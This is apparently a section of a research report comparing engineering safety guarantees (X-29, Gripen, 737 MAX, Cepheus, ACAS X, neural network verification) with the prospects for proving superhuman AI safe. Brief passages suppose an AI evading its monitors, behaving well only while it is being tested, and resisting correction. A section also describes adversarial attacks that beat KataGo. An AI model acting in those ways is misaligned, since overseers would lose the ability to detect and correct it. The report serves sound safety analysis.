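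The X-15 accident was partly due to missing mathematics, since nobody had proved that the adaptive control system would remain stable. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky) reproduces the accident in a simulation and offers a design that has such a proof. A proof might have dealt with the oscillation, but that was only the last of several problems. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) also describes electrical and instrument failures, and cockpit displays that contributed to the pilot's fatal decisions. A stability proof for the control law would not have covered any of these.

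Saab's Gripen, a fighter about half as unstable as the X-29, crashed on landing in February 1989 during one of its first test flights. A second one crashed in August 1993 at a display over Stockholm. The same test pilot, Lars Rådeström, was flying each time and survived. A limit on how fast the control surfaces can turn caused both crashes.

If a control surface can turn at up to 50 degrees a second and is commanded to swing 5 degrees each way once a second, it needs at most 31 degrees a second and follows the command exactly. If the commanded swing is 20 degrees each way, the surface would need to reach 126 degrees a second. It moves back and forth at 50 instead and falls about 0.14 seconds behind, which is a lag of 51°. *Rate limiters with phase compensation in JAS 39 Gripen* (Rundqwist, Stahl-Gunnarsson and Enhagen, 1997) gives 45° as the typical phase margin for such a fighter, so the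 lag exceeds the whole margin. A pilot who pulls harder because the aircraft seems slow to respond makes the lag worse, and soon each correction adds to the swing it was meant to stop. A study by the US National Academies describes the onset of such oscillations as "cliff-like", because the aircraft's behaviour changes abruptly once the surfaces reach their limit.

The Gripen's 45° margin was correct for small stick movements, but the model behind it was at fault because it left out the control surfaces' top speed, which mattered for large ones. After the first crash Saab redesigned the control laws, but the new version failed for similar reasons. According to FlightGlobal, Saab then added 11 software filters that restrict the pilot's commands when the surfaces approach their top speed. Engineers had known for years that the control system was troublesome. FV-nytt's *JAS-kommissionens rapport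 om Gripen-projektet* (1994) reports that a Swedish commission thought the government should have told parliament about these problems more clearly before the first crash.

Boeing's 737 MAX was stable without software, but its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat further forward. When the nose was very high, they produced extra lift that made the controls feel lighter than the rules allow. So Boeing added a program called MCAS, which tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor reported a steep angle. It used only one of the aircraft's two sensors at a time, and it could act repeatedly. Wrong readings set it off on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

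This time the fault was in Boeing's specification, which the program followed correctly. The specification relied on a single sensor, and the safety assessment assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond correctly within seconds. A proof like seL4's, that the code matched its specification, would have succeeded without preventing either crash. The revised program compares both sensors, acts only once each time the nose rises too high, and never pushes harder than the pilots can counteract.

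### What certification can establish

A regulator has to certify an airliner's design before it carries passengers, and the usual target for failures that would destroy the aircraft is fewer than one per billion flight hours. Stein says that even the best single piece of electronics fails about once in 1,000 to 10,000 hours, so engineers install several copies and use the majority output. If each of five computers has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a given hour, and they fail independently, the chance that three or more fail in that hour is about 10 × (10<sup>−4</sup>)<sup>3</sup>, or one in 100 billion.

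This arithmetic works for components that wear out but not for mistakes in a program, because every copy contains the same mistake. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by NASA's Butler and Finelli, showed that engineers also cannot measure such a low failure rate by testing. If a program fails once in a billion hours on average, testers running one copy would wait about 114,000 years for the first failure. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than that, they would need three billion hours without a failure. Butler and Finelli use a requirement ten times as strict, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, testers running 10,000 copies day and night would still wait 114 years on average for the first failure.

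Butler and Finelli extrapolate from the rate at which testers found and fixed bugs in one experimental program. The chance of failure on each input was 98% after the first fix and 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, they estimate, the testers would have to fix 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Engineers can also have separate teams write programs for the same job and have the programs vote on the result. The Airbus A320 uses two brands of processor and software written by different teams. Suppose each of three programs fails on one input in a million and receives one input a second. If they fail independently, two will fail together about once in 100 million hours. If they tend to fail on the same inputs, the system could fail as often as once in 100 hours, and finding out which figure is closer would take an impossible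 amount of testing. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Lean has several proof checkers, and they have the same weakness when they share a design.

So regulators do not ask for a measured failure rate for software. They ask for a development process that is stricter the worse a failure would be, in which engineers trace every piece of code to a requirement and test it against that requirement. The control law gets several further kinds of evidence, and each fills gaps in the others:

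- **Proof** covers every small deviation, but for linear models of the aircraft at particular speeds and heights. For NASA's new X-59, a supersonic jet that is also unstable, engineers calculated such models at 1,303 points.
- **Simulation** covers large movements, limits on the control surfaces, and thousands of random combinations of errors, though only effects that someone has put into the simulator.
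- **Flight testing** uses the real aircraft and real air. Pilots start in conditions where the models are most trustworthy and move outwards, while engineers compare each flight with the prediction.
- **The service record** includes whatever nobody thought of, but only after passengers have been exposed to it.

Butler and Finelli expected major disasters to become more frequent unless engineers radically changed how they built and checked such software. Airliners have done better. In 2003, Stein reported strong safety records for both the A320 and Boeing's 777, which also has electronic flight controls. The engineers apparently built far more reliable systems than they could have demonstrated in advance. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability anyone can justify scientifically is fairly modest. The 737 MAX went through the same certification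 process and crashed twice in its first two years of service. An aircraft's certificate is therefore evidence of the care that went into it, but far from proof that it meets the one-in-a-billion target.

### Learned components in 2026

Engineers would like to use neural networks for tasks that nobody knows how to program by hand, such as finding a runway in a camera image. They usually specify how a system should behave by breaking down requirements for the aircraft into requirements for its parts. In a conference paper, Europe's aviation regulator, EASA (2026), explains that this method may not fully describe the behaviour of a trained system. That behaviour comes largely from the training data, so regulators also need evidence about how developers chose and labelled the data.

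EASA published its first proposed rules on trustworthy AI in November 2025. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reports that a second proposal, due in 2026, would build them into the regulations for particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA released draft guidance that for the first time covers reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, and operations with no human present (EASA, 2026). It is limited to AI built for specific jobs, and EASA regards artificial general intelligence as beyond what anyone can currently certify.

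The US FAA (2024) separates "learned" AI, whose training ends before it flies, from "learning" AI, which can keep changing in service. The X-15's adaptive controller was a simple forerunner of learning AI. As quoted in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*, the FAA plans to gain experience in experimental aircraft first and suggests that learning AI may need repeated certification.

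Much of the detail on how to certify machine learning in aircraft is still missing. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for a joint industry standard on machine learning. EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists a study, due in mid-2027, of what that standard lacks for reinforcement learning. A US research report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence. The first approvals will probably be for modest functions. Dubois's *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* names warnings that an aircraft may run off the end of the runway, followed by the detection of other aircraft.

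Researchers are trying to build a case for more critical uses. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* works through an example at the strictest level for aviation software. It replaces a long list of prescribed steps with three broad claims that the developers must support: that the stated requirements capture what people want, that the system meets them, and that anything else it does is harmless. The first claim failed for the 737 MAX, and the third is hard to support for a network whose inner workings nobody understands.

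### Where the comparison with AI fails

Engineers can describe the core of the X-29's pitching motion with only two variables, the angle at which the wings meet the air and the rate at which the nose is turning. Physicists had long known the relevant laws, and engineers could measure the remaining numbers in wind tunnels and in flight. If a superhuman AI ran a company or advised a government, the system it acted on would consist of people and institutions, and nobody has equations for these that are accurate enough to prove anything. A stability margin can't make up for the lack of accurate equations, because engineers calculate the margin from a model that is already roughly right.

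Air also behaves the same way whether or not anyone has modelled it, while people may change their behaviour when they learn about a model of them. If an AI predicted that a bank would fail and customers found out, they might withdraw their money and cause the failure, or the government might step in and prevent it. Rivals who worked out the AI's decision rules could exploit them. A model of people would have to include how they respond to the AI, and their responses would change as they learned more about it.

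The comparison can also be reversed, with the AI as the plant and its overseers as the controller. The condition on delay then suggests that stronger corrections wouldn't help if the harm from an AI's mistakes doubled faster than its overseers could notice and respond. The overseers would instead need automatic monitors, much as the X-29's pilots needed computers. Unlike an aircraft, though, a goal-directed AI trying to avoid correction could look for actions that its monitors wouldn't detect.

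Test pilots can explore an aircraft's limits gradually because its behaviour at one speed is usually good evidence of its behaviour at a slightly higher one. Even so, the Gripen's abrupt oscillations surprised Saab's engineers twice. Two aircraft crashed, the same pilot survived both times, and the third design worked. Developers can also learn a lot by releasing an AI gradually. However, an AI that recognised a trial could behave well until it was over, and if a superhuman system then went wrong, its developers might not get to try a second design.

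Feedback is best at keeping a system near a target that someone else has chosen. The X-29's computers held the nose close to the angle the pilot commanded, and every proof about them concerned small departures from steady flight. People would want a superhuman AI to make large changes, such as ending a disease or reorganising an economy. Those changes would take the world far from any conditions in which anyone had measured how the world responds.

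## Guarantees for programs that play games and avoid collisions

Programs that play poker or tell pilots how to avoid other aircraft choose their own actions based on the likely outcomes, whereas the X-29's computers held the nose where the pilot wanted it. This makes them the closest precedents for a goal-directed AI. At least one has a guarantee that covers every possible opponent. Others play far better than any human but have still lost to opponents that amateurs can beat.

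### Exploitability

Suppose the loser of each game of rock-paper-scissors pays the winner 1. A player who chooses rock 40% of the time, and paper and scissors 30% each, has a small weakness. An opponent who always plays paper wins 40% of the games, loses 30% and draws the rest, for an average profit of 0.1 a game. An opponent who always plays rock would break even, and one who always plays scissors would lose an average of 0.1 a game.

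That 0.1 is the strategy's exploitability, which is how much more than the value of the game a best-responding opponent can win on average. The value is what a player wins on average when both sides play perfectly, which is zero in rock-paper-scissors. A player who chooses each option a third of the time has an exploitability of zero, because every reply wins, loses and draws equally often.

The opponent in this definition can be arbitrarily clever and know the whole strategy, but not the outcome of the next random choice. Low exploitability therefore protects a player against opponents far more intelligent than the strategy's designers. It doesn't make the player good at winning, because someone who plays rock, paper and scissors at random and equally often wins nothing, on average, even from an opponent who always plays rock.

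### Learning from regret

Nobody could write down an unexploitable poker strategy by hand, but a program can approach one by playing against itself and tracking its regret. The regret for an action is how much more the program would have won so far by always choosing that action. Suppose a program learning rock-paper-scissors plays rock in its first game and loses to paper. Paper would have drawn, so its regret is 1. Scissors would have won, so its regret is 2. A rule called regret matching then has the program choose actions in proportion to their positive regrets, so it plays paper a third of the time and scissors two thirds. Mathematicians have proved that under this rule the average regret per game shrinks towards zero, whatever the opponent does.

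The program's current strategy may keep chasing its opponent's from rock to paper to scissors and back. The average of all its strategies is better behaved, at least in a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Suppose that after many games player 1 has won u a game on average, so player 2 has won −u, and that neither player's average regret is above ε. Then:

- Against player 2's average strategy, no fixed way of playing wins player 1 more than u + ε a game.
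- Against player 1's average strategy, no fixed way of playing wins player 2 more than −u + ε a game.

Adding the two limits cancels u and leaves 2ε. The value of the game also cancels, because it is equal and opposite for the two players. The exploitabilities of the two average strategies therefore add up to at most 2ε, and since neither can be negative, each is at most 2ε. As the regrets shrink, the average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

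Poker has far too many strategies for a program to track the regret for each one. A toy version with six cards and 288 decision points, described by Bowling, Burch and colleagues in *Heads-up Limit Hold’em Poker is Solved*, has more than 10<sup>86</sup> strategies even if players never randomise. Counterfactual regret minimisation, or CFR, instead keeps a separate regret for each action at each decision point. It weights each regret by how likely the cards and the opponent's choices were to lead to that point, as if the player had been trying to get there. Together, these local regrets put an upper limit on the regret for any complete strategy, so making them all small keeps that regret small too.

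### Cepheus

In 2015, Bowling and colleagues used an algorithm called CFR+ to produce Cepheus, a program that plays heads-up limit Texas hold'em. This two-player form of poker has fixed bet sizes, a limited number of raises, and about 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> decision points.

Oskari Tammelin, a hobbyist, had invented CFR+. According to *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021), CFR+ differs from CFR in that it resets negative regrets to zero after each round, updates the two players in turn, and gives later strategies more weight in the average. Because of the reset, an action that has long done badly is played again as soon as it proves useful. The computation took 68.5 days on 4,800 processor cores.

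Cepheus has an exploitability of 0.000986 big blinds (the unit of stakes) a game. With a big blind of $10, a perfect opponent would win about one cent a hand. Bowling and colleagues imagined such an opponent playing 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years. Over those 61 million or so hands, the opponent could expect to win roughly 60,000 big blinds. But luck would give that total a standard deviation of about 39,000, so Cepheus would still have about a 6% chance of finishing ahead. The team called the game "essentially" solved because nobody could reliably distinguish the strategy from a perfect one in a lifetime of play.

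This figure rests on a direct calculation of how much the best possible opponent would win, not on the theorem about average strategies. The team had noticed that the players' current strategies were also becoming hard to exploit, so they skipped the averaging and used those. Farina, Kroer and Sandholm later found a gap in the published proof that CFR+ works. The proof relied on a theorem linking regret to exploitability that did not allow for the players updating in turn. *Revisiting CFR+ and Alternating Updates* (2018) repaired the proof, but Cepheus's figure did not depend on it. As with CompCert's register allocator, the guarantee comes from checking the answer. The checking program itself still has to be trusted. The team tested it on small games and against independent calculations, but did not prove it correct.

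Direct calculation is much harder in no-limit poker, where players can bet any amount. *DeepStack* (2017) presents a program for that game that looks a few moves ahead and uses a neural network to estimate what the resulting positions are worth. Its theorem says that after d rounds of this, each using T iterations of a form of CFR, the exploitability is at most:

- (d + 1)k/√T + (2d + 1)jε

Here k and j are constants that depend on the game, and ε is a limit on the network's errors. More computing time shrinks the first term but not the second. Developers can measure a network's errors on the positions they test, but the theorem requires a limit that holds in every position that play could reach, including those an opponent deliberately steers towards.

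### Why a third player breaks the guarantee

In a game where three players choose heads or tails at the same time, a player who differs from the other two pays 1 to each of them. Everyone tossing a fair coin is an equilibrium, and each player then breaks even on average. But if two players always choose heads while the third keeps tossing a coin, the third differs from them half the time and loses an average of 1 per game. An equilibrium only rules out gains for a player who changes strategy alone, but these two gain by changing together, which they could do without communicating.

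Everyone always choosing heads is also an equilibrium, and so is everyone always choosing tails. A player who has learned to choose heads pays 2 every game when playing with two who have learned to choose tails. This can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game, where any equilibrium strategy guarantees at least the value of the game against every opponent.

Regret minimisation may not find an equilibrium with three players. Each player's regret depends on what the other two did in the same round, and averaging each player's strategy separately discards any correlation between the players' choices. Programs have still beaten professionals at six-player poker, but without a guarantee like the one for Cepheus.

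### Superhuman Go programs that lost

Go is a two-player zero-sum game, so a strategy with zero exploitability exists. Nobody can compute it, because the game has about 10<sup>172</sup> states. The strongest programs learn by playing against themselves and have long been better than any human. Idealised versions of this training provably converge to an equilibrium, but real training covers only the positions that come up when a program plays opponents much like itself.

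In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained a second program, the adversary, by having it play repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could use KataGo's neural network to evaluate any position and predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's weights.

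The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, and trained a new adversary. This one got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring.

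| Positions KataGo searched per move | Second adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 | 95.7% |
| 10 million | 72% |

The first two rows are for KataGo with the ban on early passing, and the last is for the ordinary version. The researchers estimate that KataGo was already much stronger than the best human players when it searched 4,096 positions a move. Training the second adversary took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

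These win rates put a lower limit on KataGo's exploitability. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, an opponent who wins 72% of games averages 0.44. The game's value is zero when the players take each colour equally often, so KataGo's exploitability was at least 0.44, out of a maximum of 1, even when it searched ten million positions per move.

The adversaries lose to human amateurs, who have no chance against KataGo. So a program's results against strong opponents can be very bad evidence of its worst-case performance. Human experts also learned to use the ring attack without a computer's help and beat several superhuman programs with it.

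KataGo's developers responded by adding positions with such rings to its training, eventually in a few tenths of a percent of its games. The new networks defended well against the original adversary, but after Wang and colleagues trained that adversary further, it won 47% of its games against a version that searched 4,096 positions a move. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports attacks on later networks with more than twice as much of this defensive training. A new adversary won 56% of games against the May 2024 network, which searched 65,536 positions a move, and a human expert could reproduce the attacks. The researchers also tried repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of network, but newly trained adversaries beat those too.

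KataGo has changed since 2024, so these win rates may not hold for the 2025 and 2026 versions. Better defences still don't give it a guarantee, because the Cepheus team could calculate the best response to their program in poker, but Go is far too large for anyone to do the same for KataGo.

### ACAS X and its table of advice

The FAA led the development of ACAS X, which is meant to replace the collision-avoidance system that large passenger aircraft now have to carry. Its designers wrote a probabilistic model of how aircraft move and how pilots respond, and set a penalty for each bad outcome, such as a near-collision or an unnecessary alert. A computer then worked out the advice with the lowest expected penalty in every situation and stored the results in a table, so the designers didn't need to write rules for when to warn a pilot.

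Suppose that a near-collision carries a penalty of 10,000 and an alert carries a penalty of 1. If the chance of a near-collision is 1 in 1,000 without an alert and 1 in 50,000 with one, the expected penalty is 10 without an alert and 1.2 with one, so the system alerts. If the chance without an alert is only 1 in 100,000, the expected penalty without one is 0.1, so the system does not alert. The table is optimal on average, given the model and the penalties, but it accepts some risk by design and could be wrong wherever the model is wrong.

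In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) studied the system's worst case instead. A hybrid system combines continuous motion, described by equations, with sudden decisions such as a new piece of advice. They used a theorem prover to establish the positions and speeds at which each piece of advice keeps two aircraft apart.

In a simplified example of such a result, two aircraft approach each other head-on at the same height. A near-collision means coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The system advises one pilot to climb at 25 feet per second. The pilot takes 5 seconds to react, then the aircraft accelerates upwards at 8 feet per second squared. It reaches the required rate after 3.1 seconds, having climbed 39 feet, and needs another 2.4 seconds to climb the remaining 61. The advice is therefore safe only if,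 when it is given, the aircraft are at least 10.6 seconds away from coming within 500 feet horizontally. Jeannin and colleagues proved conditions of this sort for a continuous range of situations, which no number of simulations could cover.

The researchers could then compare the conditions with the real table. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, an earlier paper by Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, discusses cases in which the then-current version of ACAS X gave advice that conflicted with their safety theorem. A conflict doesn't prove that the aircraft would have collided, since the system can change its advice a moment later. In some cases, the designers might also have deliberately accepted a tiny risk in exchange for fewer alerts. But they learned which situations to examine while the system was still in development.

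The theorem depends on what it assumes about the other aircraft. In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) point out that earlier analyses severely restricted that aircraft's manoeuvres, which limited how far their guarantees applied to real encounters. They treated the encounter as a game between two independent players and proved that one aircraft has a winning strategy, meaning it can avoid a collision whatever the other does within the limits of the model. This is the same kind of guarantee as low exploitability, but for continuous motion.

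### Proving things about a neural network

ACAS Xu, the drone version of the ACAS X collision avoidance system, gives turning advice to an aircraft. Its lookup table took up more than two gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce it in less than three megabytes. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance and angle to the other aircraft, and scores five possible pieces of advice.

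Earlier certification work on ACAS Xu had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network could still give bad advice between the tested points. *Reluplex* (2017) describes a tool that Guy Katz and colleagues built to rule this out for particular properties. Each ACAS Xu network contains 300 ReLUs, units that leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero.

A network with two ReLUs shows the method. One receives x, the other receives −x, and the network adds their outputs. Suppose we want to prove that the sum is at most 1 when x is between −1 and 1. Each ReLU's output lies between 0 and 1, so a quick estimate only shows that the sum is at most 2. But if x is positive or zero, the second ReLU gives zero and the sum is x. If x is negative, the first gives zero and the sum is −x. In both cases the sum is at most 1.

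With 300 ReLUs there are 2<sup>300</sup> combinations of cases, or about 10<sup>90</sup>. Reluplex avoided most of them by splitting into cases only when it had to. Splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to determine the cases for the rest.

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some of them on many of the networks. One property, which held for all 42 networks they tested, was that a network never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and within certain ranges of speed and distance. They ran 171 checks across the ten properties, of which 130 succeeded, 36 found a counterexample and 5 ran out of time. One property took 50 hours to prove for a single network.

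Of the 36 counterexamples, 35 violated one property, which required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The researchers later looked at what the networks did and decided that these violations were acceptable, because the networks have a strong tendency to repeat their previous advice. So the checks exposed a specification that was stricter than people wanted.

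Reluplex also used floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers, and its developers acknowledged that they could not guarantee its results were free of rounding errors.

### How far verification reached by 2026

These checks have become much faster. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools each settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems, with a limit of about two minutes per problem. The properties held in 139 cases and failed in 47. The field is also growing. The previous year's contest had eight teams (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and the 2026 results include 13 tools. The second-place tool, Vibecheck, was "vibe-coded", meaning that AI wrote much of it.

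The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014 with 138 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The winning tool proved all 18 properties that the organisers set for it. Leading AI companies rarely publish the sizes of their models, but Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released openly in July 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG-16.

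Depth and architecture matter as well as size. The competition included two small image classifiers built as transformers, the type of network used in today's large language models. The classifiers had two and three layers, while large language models have dozens. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 problems on these classifiers, and the next best tool managed 123. ACT's perfect score deserves some caution because the tool gave ten wrong answers on other problems. The test's designers had also removed most transformer cases with a known counterexample, so a faulty tool could easily have gone unnoticed.

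Probably no method can verify every ReLU network quickly, because the problem is NP-complete. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) describe memory as the practical limit in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*. They halved the memory needed for a network with about a billion parameters by splitting the calculation between two graphics processors, but that network had only one hidden layer. When they applied the same method to a much smaller network with six layers, the bounds on the output moved by more than 700, which would make them useless for most proofs. A second method kept the bounds identical but saved less memory.

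Verification tools can themselves be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer. The organisers hope to eventually require tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check, as SAT solvers already do.

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. One competition network sorts small photographs into ten categories and gets 84% right, while ordinary networks exceed 95% on the same task. Its developers could prove that 66% of the test photographs keep their correct label when every pixel's brightness changes by up to 2 parts in 255.

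Most of the larger networks in the competition were checked for this same kind of property, called local robustness. A network is locally robust around an example if its answer stays the same for every input within a small distance of that example. Each photograph needs its own proof, which covers only that photograph and its near-copies.

In one of the more ambitious sets of competition problems, the winning tool settled 80 questions about whether a neural network would keep a simulated drone stable. It used Lyapunov functions from control engineering and proved stability in 68 of them. A second neural network replaced the drone's equations of motion, so the proofs apply to a real drone only as far as that network is accurate.

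Another set of claims came from chatbots. Two networks with 128 hidden units each had to recognise certain sentences, such as a user asking whether they were talking to a robot, however someone rephrased them. The best tools settled all 1,080 claims and found that 662 were false. The proof did not cover the language model that first turned each sentence into a list of numbers.

Researchers have begun to apply such methods inside language models. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a model from 2019. They certified, for instance, that one component's attention stays highest on the same word when the numbers representing the input change slightly. These changes were typically only 3% to 7% as large as those from replacing one word or word fragment with its nearest neighbour, so the certificates don't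 cover even a single substitution. The results for the whole model also rely on an error estimate from samples. The team doubled this estimate for safety, which is reasonable engineering practice but doesn't make the results a guarantee.

A weaker aim is to limit the probability of harmful outputs instead of ruling out such outputs entirely. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a method for this, and notes that adapting existing techniques for rare events to language models is an open challenge. People disagree about whether anyone could reason about a large model's parameters well enough to prove much more.

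### Where the comparison with AI fails

Cepheus is in some ways the best precedent in this report for a guarantee about a superhuman AI. Its strategy is too large for anyone to read, it plays better than its makers, and no opponent can beat it by more than a known amount. But this guarantee assumes that an opponent can only bet, call, raise or fold. It would be worthless against someone who saw the program's cards reflected in a window or broke into its computer, and poker players rely on other people to prevent this. Outside a game, nobody has a complete list of what an AI or its opponents might do, so nobody can calculate the worst case.

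The rules of poker also define success. The designers of ACAS X had to decide how many unnecessary alerts were worth accepting to avoid one near-collision, even though the system has only one narrow job. For an AI that advised a government, people would have to decide how much weight to give almost everything they care about.

The guarantee for Cepheus protects the program's winnings, not the people who play against it. If a superhuman AI pursued the wrong goal, a proof that no opponent could exploit it would be bad news, because its opponents would include the people trying to stop it. A world of many people, companies and AI systems is also neither two-player nor zero-sum, so even a perfect equilibrium strategy could fail there, as the coin-tosser's did.

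The properties proved about neural networks are also narrow. The ten ACAS Xu properties do not include a guarantee that two aircraft will never collide. Engineers could state these properties only because the networks have five inputs with physical meanings, so "directly ahead" can be defined as a range of angles and distances. Nobody knows how to specify which inputs would lead a language model to cause harm. Proofs of local robustness avoid this problem by taking the model's answer to one example as given and showing that the model gives the same answer to every nearby input, but that answer may be a bad one.

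## The argument from these cases to goal-directed superhuman AI

People who cite these cases as evidence about advanced AI disagree about who would write the proofs, and about whether the proofs would concern the AI itself, its outputs or something engineers build around it. An objection to one version of the argument may therefore not apply to another.

### An AI that proves its own changes

Yudkowsky (2008), in the chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, disputes the claim that nobody could build a reliably friendly AI because a powerful AI could rewrite its own code and remove any constraint. He argues that being able to change one's goals is no reason to do so. He would refuse a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he currently doesn't want people to die. An AI might keep its goals for the same reason, but it could still change them by accident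 while trying to improve itself.

Chip designers have to avoid mistakes because they can't patch a finished chip with 155 million transistors. To prove a design correct, an engineer chooses each intermediate statement, a complex program finds a formal proof of it, and a simple program checks every step. A proof of ten billion steps can then be as trustworthy as a proof of ten. Yudkowsky suggests that an AI could combine the engineer's inventiveness with the checker's reliability, and so modify itself many times without losing its goals.

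This is a claim about the AI's own proofs, which people might be unable to follow. People would still have to give the AI the right initial goals, and the chip precedent doesn't help with that. Yudkowsky distinguishes technical failures, where a system doesn't work the way its makers think it does, from philosophical failures, where they set out to build the wrong thing, and proof helps only with technical failures.

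The chip comparison also leaves out a difficulty that Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described in 2013, which arises because an AI's successor, unlike a chip, would act on theorems. Suppose an AI acts only when it has proved that the action is safe, and is considering whether to build a successor that follows the same rule. The simplest argument for building it would be that the successor will act only on proved statements, and that proved statements are true. But Martin Löb's 1955 theorem shows that a consistent logic strong enough for arithmetic can prove "if this statement has a proof, it is true" only for statements that it can already prove. The AI therefore can't prove in advance that whatever its successor proves will be true. It could approve a successor that used a weaker logic, but then each generation would be able to prove less than the last. Researchers have proposed partial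 solutions.

### Learning algorithms with proved limits on regret

Vanessa Kosoy hopes that people will find learning algorithms whose safety they can prove by assuming conjectures as well supported as those of cryptography. The theorems would limit regret, which here means how much worse a learner does than if it had understood its surroundings from the start. A regret bound directly describes an algorithm's behaviour and, unlike a cryptographic reduction, does not require harmful plans to be hard to find.

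Most regret bounds assume that a learner can recover from its mistakes. Suppose an AI must go through one of two doors and has no evidence about which one leads to permanent disaster. Whatever rule it follows, it has at least an even chance of disaster under one arrangement of the doors, and it can't recover by learning later. In a 2019 paper, Kosoy let the learner hand some decisions to an adviser who avoids such traps, and proved a regret bound for the learner and adviser together. The proof covered only settings with finitely many states, actions and hypotheses.

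As in the best precedents, the same people produce the algorithm and its proof. But this approach needs an adviser who can recognise a disastrous action, which people may be unable to do when a superhuman AI is choosing among plans they don't understand. The strongest current models don't run algorithms with regret bounds of this kind. Cryptography's standard of evidence also looks a little less reassuring now that an AI has refuted the 3SUM hypothesis.

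### Proofs from an AI that nobody trusts

The most optimistic argument is that people could accept a proof even from an AI they distrusted, because no intelligence, however great, can prove a false theorem from true assumptions. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro want AI to discover useful algorithms, turn them into code and prove that the code meets its specification. People would control the specification, with AI helping them make it complete, and the AI would not be allowed to write the proof checker. They mention one existing checker that is only 300 lines of Python.

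Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect anyone to verify large neural networks directly. They think a network's advantage lies in learning, and that another AI could extract what it has learned and rewrite it as ordinary software. Chips and other hardware would then run only programs that come with a proof. If terrorists tried to release an engineered virus, the design software, the processors, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each block them in the same way.

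The premise is about logic, but a proof checker is a program and can make errors. In July, Lean's accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. Using several independent checkers would make that much less likely. The plan has a larger gap, because nobody has yet turned a large language model into ordinary code with similar abilities, as it requires. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that an AI may need roughly human-level general intelligence before it can write down everything it knows as code, which some researchers think would be too late. They place more hope in having a separate AI study the network from outside.

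They also argue that no other approach can guarantee safety. A computer has a finite number of states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful AI may find that way. This is true of proofs that exist in principle. But a machine with just 1,000 bits of memory has 2<sup>1000</sup> states, and the shortest proof of some true property could be too long for anyone to find or store. The lack of a known proof therefore doesn't show that a system has a flaw. In practice, large programs without proofs usually have flaws, so the warning is sensible even though they overstate the argument.

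### A gatekeeper between the AI and the world

David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a less demanding design in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* in 2024. It doesn't require anyone to understand the AI, because a gatekeeper checks each output before it takes effect. The gatekeeper has three parts:

- **A world model** describes what could happen after each possible output.
- **A safety specification** describes which of those outcomes are acceptable.
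- **A verifier** proves that an output satisfies the specification according to the world model, or that the chance of a violation is below some limit.

On an electricity grid, for example, the AI might propose which power stations to run tomorrow. The world model would cover demand, weather and equipment failures, and the specification might require that no line carry more than its rated load. If the verifier could prove that the chance of an overload was below one in a million, the grid would follow the plan. Otherwise it would use a conventional one. The AI would then have the same role as CompCert's register allocator, which can use any search method because a checker proved correct examines its answer.

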